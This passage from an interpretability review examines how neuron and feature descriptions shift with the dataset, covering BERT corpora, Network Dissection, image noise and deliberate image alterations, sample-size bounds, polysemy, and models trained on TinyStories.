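The remaining reason is the annotators themselves. The most generous reported 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest 0.56.

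A few unusual sentences also turned up repeatedly. In the Quora corpus, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of top-ten places. The apparent meanings persisted when the researchers removed these sentences, so outliers weren't their main cause.

Comparing the activation values would often have shown that the annotators were comparing strong activations from one corpus with weaker ones from another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, for each neuron and pair of corpora, whether the two ranges of top-ten values overlapped. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other.

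Some directions did keep a consistent relation to particular words. The researchers sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. About 1.6% of neuron-word pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora, compared with about 0.06% expected if the trends in different corpora were unrelated. These trends use the whole range of activations, which may be why they are more consistent across corpora than patterns among ten extreme sentences.

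#### The place matters as well as the text

BERT's output vector has no strongly privileged basis, so we would expect its coordinates to be no more legible than random directions. In AlexNet, by contrast, rotating the units removed most of the concept detectors.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 of BERT and believe the same thing happens there. Their result shows that top examples from one corpus can mislead, but they didn't test MLP neurons, so the figure of 2.5 patterns shouldn't be applied to those. A useful test would repeat the blind ratings on an MLP layer, again with random directions for comparison.

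### Changing the images

Units other than MLP neurons can also have a privileged basis, and in image networks their labels can depend on the dataset too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to the second-to-last layer of a scene classifier, using two collections of labeled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. 123 neurons matched a concept well enough to get a label from each collection, and for about half of them the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

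Polysemantic neurons seem to explain few of these disagreements. Of the 69 neurons with very different labels in the paper's fuller count, only seven responded to both concepts strongly enough to pass the method's threshold. The method can only assign concepts that a collection contains, so it may pick a poor match when a better one is missing or rare. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Some labels also barely passed the threshold. Neuron 257 was labelled a tent detector with an overlap of 0.042, just above the threshold of 0.04, while its overlap with buses in the other collection was 0.279.

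Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's final layer on the new images to imitate its original predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so ADE20k seems closer to the training data. Using similar images makes a neuron's label more relevant to the network's usual behavior, but it can't reveal a role that is also rare in the training data.

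#### Slight noise

Even tiny changes to the same images can change a neuron's description. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng added random noise to the images used to label neurons in VGG16, an older image classifier. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) that writes a phrase describing the image regions that activate a neuron most. The table shows the share of neurons in the deepest convolutional layer whose description changed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and people can't easily see even the strongest noise.

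| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The study's figure of 28% therefore applies to MILAN in one layer. Network Dissection compares activations with fixed human markings, so its labels can change only if the neurons' activations do. MILAN also passes the noisy images to a captioning model, which may describe the same region differently. Even on clean images, MILAN can miss part of what a neuron responds to. Its description of one neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes leaves out the cupcakes.

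Deliberate changes to the images affected the neurons' labels far more than random noise did. Srivastava and colleagues altered fewer than 10% of the images, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255, and this changed the Network Dissection labels of about 96% of the neurons they tested in that layer. Altering 4% of the images was enough to make a bus detector look like a bed detector. The network stayed the same, and the neuron did respond to beds in the altered images. An auditor who relies on images supplied by a model's developer could therefore reach a false conclusion from accurate measurements.

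#### How many inputs are enough

Some disagreement between datasets is ordinary sampling error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large a sample is enough to control it. One of the scores they consider is AUROC, the probability that a neuron is more active on a random input with a concept than on a random input without it. Suppose we compare the neuron with M candidate concepts, each present in a share ρ of the inputs. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that every measured score is within r of its true value, it is enough to use this many inputs:

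n = ln(2M/δ) / (2r²ρ(1 − ρ))

For 1,000 candidate concepts, a 95% probability and an error of at most 0.05, this gives:

| Share of inputs with the concept | Inputs that suffice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8,500 |
| 1% | 214,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.1 million |

The formula gives a safe sample size, though a smaller sample may work in practice. The formula's sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the concept's frequency, so narrow concepts need much more data.

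Simple accuracy converges faster but can be nearly useless for rare concepts. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron fires on 5% of inputs and a concept occurs in 0.1%. The concept is present in only 1.8% of the inputs that activate the neuron, yet the two agree on 95.08% of all inputs, barely more than the 95% agreement that a description would get if it never applied to anything.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng also resample the inputs many times, with replacement, to see which labels a neuron could plausibly have. This shows when a label depends on a few examples that happened to be in the sample, but not what would happen with a different corpus, since a feature missing from the original inputs will be missing from every resample.

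### The same word or the same meaning

If a neuron fires on the word "bank" in texts about both money and rivers, "fires on the word *bank*" is a short description that predicts its behavior perfectly. A test based on topics would still classify the neuron as polysemantic, because it responds to two meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) investigated how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from such shared words.

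They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings, from text in which people had marked the meaning of each word. They then paired sentences in four ways:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

For each pair, they measured the similarity S of the MLP activations at the two target words. They summarized the results with a ratio:

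R = (S(same word only) − S(same meaning only)) / (S(both) − S(neither))

The ratio is 0 if sharing a word and sharing a meaning produce equal similarity, and 1 if all of the similarity comes from sharing a word.

Sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The ratio was highest in the first layer and usually much lower near the end, but it didn't fall steadily:

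| Model | First layer | Lowest value | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

In ELECTRA, which reads text in both directions like BERT, the ratio reached its minimum about halfway through and then more than doubled.

Much of the effect in early layers probably comes directly from the input. A word has the same embedding each time it appears, whatever it means there. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the same ratio from the embeddings and got 0.71 for GPT-2, barely below the 0.74 in its first MLP layer. They describe the difference as amplification by the model, but it is simpler to say that the model starts with the word and gradually adds information about its meaning.

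These ratios describe whole layers. To see how many individual neurons are affected, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons in GPT-2 that respond reliably to one word and lowered those neurons' polysemanticity scores. This reclassified 6.5% of the neurons originally flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative estimate because they considered only the 50 best detectors for each word. Shared words therefore explain part of the apparent polysemanticity, but about nine in ten flagged neurons are still classified as polysemantic after this correction.

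They also report that about 57% of input pairs that activate a flagged neuron share a word. The sentences were chosen for their ambiguous words, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. SAE features have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both meanings, and an SAE with four times as many features did no better.

The two-by-two design is also useful for examining a single neuron. If all the neuron's top examples are about loans and contain "bank", we can't tell from them whether it detects the word or the topic. Testing it on sentences about river banks and on sentences about lenders that don't contain "bank" would distinguish the two.

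### Patterns that belong to the data

A more general objection applies to every method that describes activations. Activations are calculated from the inputs, so they reflect regularities in the inputs even when the model does not use those regularities. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If every example in the dataset lies on a curve, the activations will trace a version of that curve. A researcher might mistake the curve for something the model has learned.

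Ordinary datasets contain many such coincidences. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that might detect planes or only planes in the sky. If nearly every photograph of a plane also shows the sky, both descriptions fit the neuron's activations.

Patterns in the data can make even an untrained model's neurons look legible. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) looked for neurons whose activations identify texts about a given concept. A model with random weights already had such neurons, concentrated in its first layer, because texts about the same concept often share words. That concentration increased early in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings, common quality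 measures and automatic descriptions didn't distinguish SAEs trained on real Pythia models from those trained on randomly initialized ones. These results show that a good description score isn't enough to establish that the model learned the concept, but they don't show that training adds nothing.

Even an accurate description of each neuron can miss the quantity that the model uses. For example, ten ReLU neurons might together approximate x². Each neuron has a simple description, such as "x is above 3", but the next layer uses only their weighted sum. Someone who studied the neurons separately would have no reason to think of x².

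Researchers can test whether the model uses what a neuron's description names. They can change the neuron and see whether the output changes as the description predicts, or check that the neuron's output weights fit the description, as Elhage and colleagues did for the base64 neuron. If planes and sky usually appear together in the data, researchers can separate them by showing the network a plane in a hangar and an empty sky. They can also run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and count only how much better the trained model scores.

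Some researchers go further and want to study the weights instead of the activations, since the weights contain everything the model computes. But we can't tell from the weights alone what a neuron represents. We could know exactly how a classifier separates A from B without knowing whether it is safe, if we didn't know what A and B were. Inputs connect the weights to things in the world, so even a method based on weights needs example inputs at some point.

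### Training on narrow text

Training a model on narrower text might also make its neurons more legible. A model trained on children's stories doesn't have to represent patent law or HTTP requests, so it has fewer features to fit into its neurons. But there is little direct evidence for this effect.

The claim comes mainly from *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), which introduced the collection of simple stories used in several experiments described earlier. Eldan and Li trained a model with 1 million parameters on the collection, ran 20 stories (about 8,000 tokens) through it, and looked at the tokens that most activated each of four neurons. One neuron fired on pronouns used as the subject of a sentence, one on action verbs, and one on adjectives. The fourth, chosen because it had the largest activations, fired when a story first introduced its main character. In GPT-2 XL, which has about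 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web text, the two neurons they examined had no apparent role.

The comparison involves six neurons, and the models differ greatly in size as well as training text. It is also unfair to GPT-2 XL, because both models were run on the same children's stories. If a GPT-2 XL neuron detects something that occurs once per million tokens of web text, even 8,000 tokens of ordinary web text would have less than a 1% chance of including it, and children's stories may never include it. The neuron's "top examples" would then be weak activations with no common cause. The layers weren't comparable either, since the GPT-2 XL neurons came from layer 12 of 48 and three of the small model's four neurons came from its second-to-last layer. In Pythia, the early layers contained the most thoroughly mixed neurons. Eldan and Li call the evidence preliminary.

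Later work suggests that narrow text isn't enough to make neurons legible. In *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, Anders (2024) applied an SAE to a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. More than 400 of the SAE's features pointed more toward one neuron than toward any other, and the most interpretable features mostly didn't line up with any neuron. That neuron is an extreme case, and the SAE may have split some features too finely. But the neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary dense model, also trained on TinyStories, scored only slightly better than guessing.

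In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, the dense story model did somewhat better on new text than the small Pythia model. The difference is in the expected direction, but the models have different architectures and the test was of weights rather than neurons.

#### More varied stories

*TinyStories* is repetitive as well as simple. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that 59% of the stories in *TinyStories* contain "once upon a time". They used varied prompts to generate a new collection, SimpleStories, in which the most common four-word phrase appears in 7.5% of stories. They say that models trained on it are more interpretable, which would mean that *more* varied text helps.

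The researchers compared two one-layer models, one trained on TinyStories and the other on SimpleStories. The MLP layers were simple enough for the researchers to calculate directly from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. More of the strongest connections in the TinyStories model linked whole words that often appear together than in the SimpleStories model. The strongest connection made "once" the likely first word of a story. Another 6–10% of the strongest connections involved stray characters left in the dataset by mistake. In the SimpleStories model, the connections between words were spread more evenly.

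This shows that quirks of the training text end up in the weights, but Finke and colleagues didn't examine neurons, so it doesn't show that either model's neurons are easier to describe. A neuron devoted to a quirk like "once upon a time" would be very legible, though not very interesting.

#### What narrow training leaves out

If narrow text does make neurons more legible, this may be partly because its concepts are simpler. Korznikov and colleagues report that neurons in their story models specialize in surface grammar, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions. Models of this size trained on such text can't learn features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or connections across long passages. Legible neurons in a story model are therefore useful for testing methods, but we can't infer from them how legible a larger model's neurons for harder concepts would be.

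The mix of text in a broad corpus can also affect how neurons specialize. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found sets of neurons selective for particular languages. Disabling the neurons for a language raised the loss on that language by 1.82 to 3.37 nats, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 6 to 29. A comparison with a different division of the data gave a null result. Languages share few words, so a model can separate them more easily than two subjects discussed in the same language.

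The subject of a text can still affect which neurons matter. In OLMoE, whose router already filters each expert's inputs, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the most important 6.25% of neurons for different samples of text. After 20 billion tokens of training, two samples from the same domain shared 70.5% of these neurons, compared with 20.8% for samples from different domains. The gap stayed close to 50 percentage points for the rest of training, but many of the neurons changed. Neuron rankings at the first checkpoint and at the end of pretraining had a correlation of only 0.337. A description written for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one, even if the model is just as specialized overall.

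A convincing test would train the same architecture on narrow text and on broad text, each from several random starting points. Researchers could then score each model's neurons on text like its own training data and on a shared broad corpus. Using only the shared corpus would repeat the mismatch in the GPT-2 comparison, while using only text like each model's training data would make the narrow model's task easier.

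### Narrow and broad inputs

Once a model is trained, restricting the inputs can't make a neuron monosemantic, but it can make the neuron's role in a particular task much clearer. If a neuron responds to 50 features and only one of them occurs in the task, a description of that feature is enough to predict what the neuron does there. Narrow inputs also make controlled experiments possible. A researcher can change "secretary" to "secretaries" and keep the rest of the sentence fixed, whereas two random passages from the web differ in many ways. Arora and colleagues relied on this kind of control to find small circuits for templated sentences.

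Applying the resulting description outside the task is a mistake. Broad inputs can reveal the neuron's other roles, but they make each role harder to see, and the most common role can fill the top examples, leaving no room for the others. Ordinary web text is broad, but it would still hide feature B in this section's opening example.

Sorting a broad corpus by type of text can help without new data. Suppose B occurs only in legal contracts, where it appears once per thousand tokens, and contracts make up 0.1% of the corpus. B then occurs once per million tokens overall, as before, and a single list of 20 top examples has a 2% chance of including it. If A is as common in contracts as elsewhere, a list drawn only from contracts will contain about ten As and ten Bs. This works only if the researcher separates out the right type of text. When B is scattered across the corpus, it is better to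 remove the examples that the current description explains and look at the strongest ones that remain.

How much a missing role matters depends on what the description is for. In the original corpus, "this neuron detects A" is correct for 99.9% of the neuron's firing. It summarizes the neuron's typical behavior very well, and adding B would barely improve a score calculated on ordinary text. But if someone uses the neuron to monitor a model for A and then deploys the model to review contracts, half of the alarms will be false.
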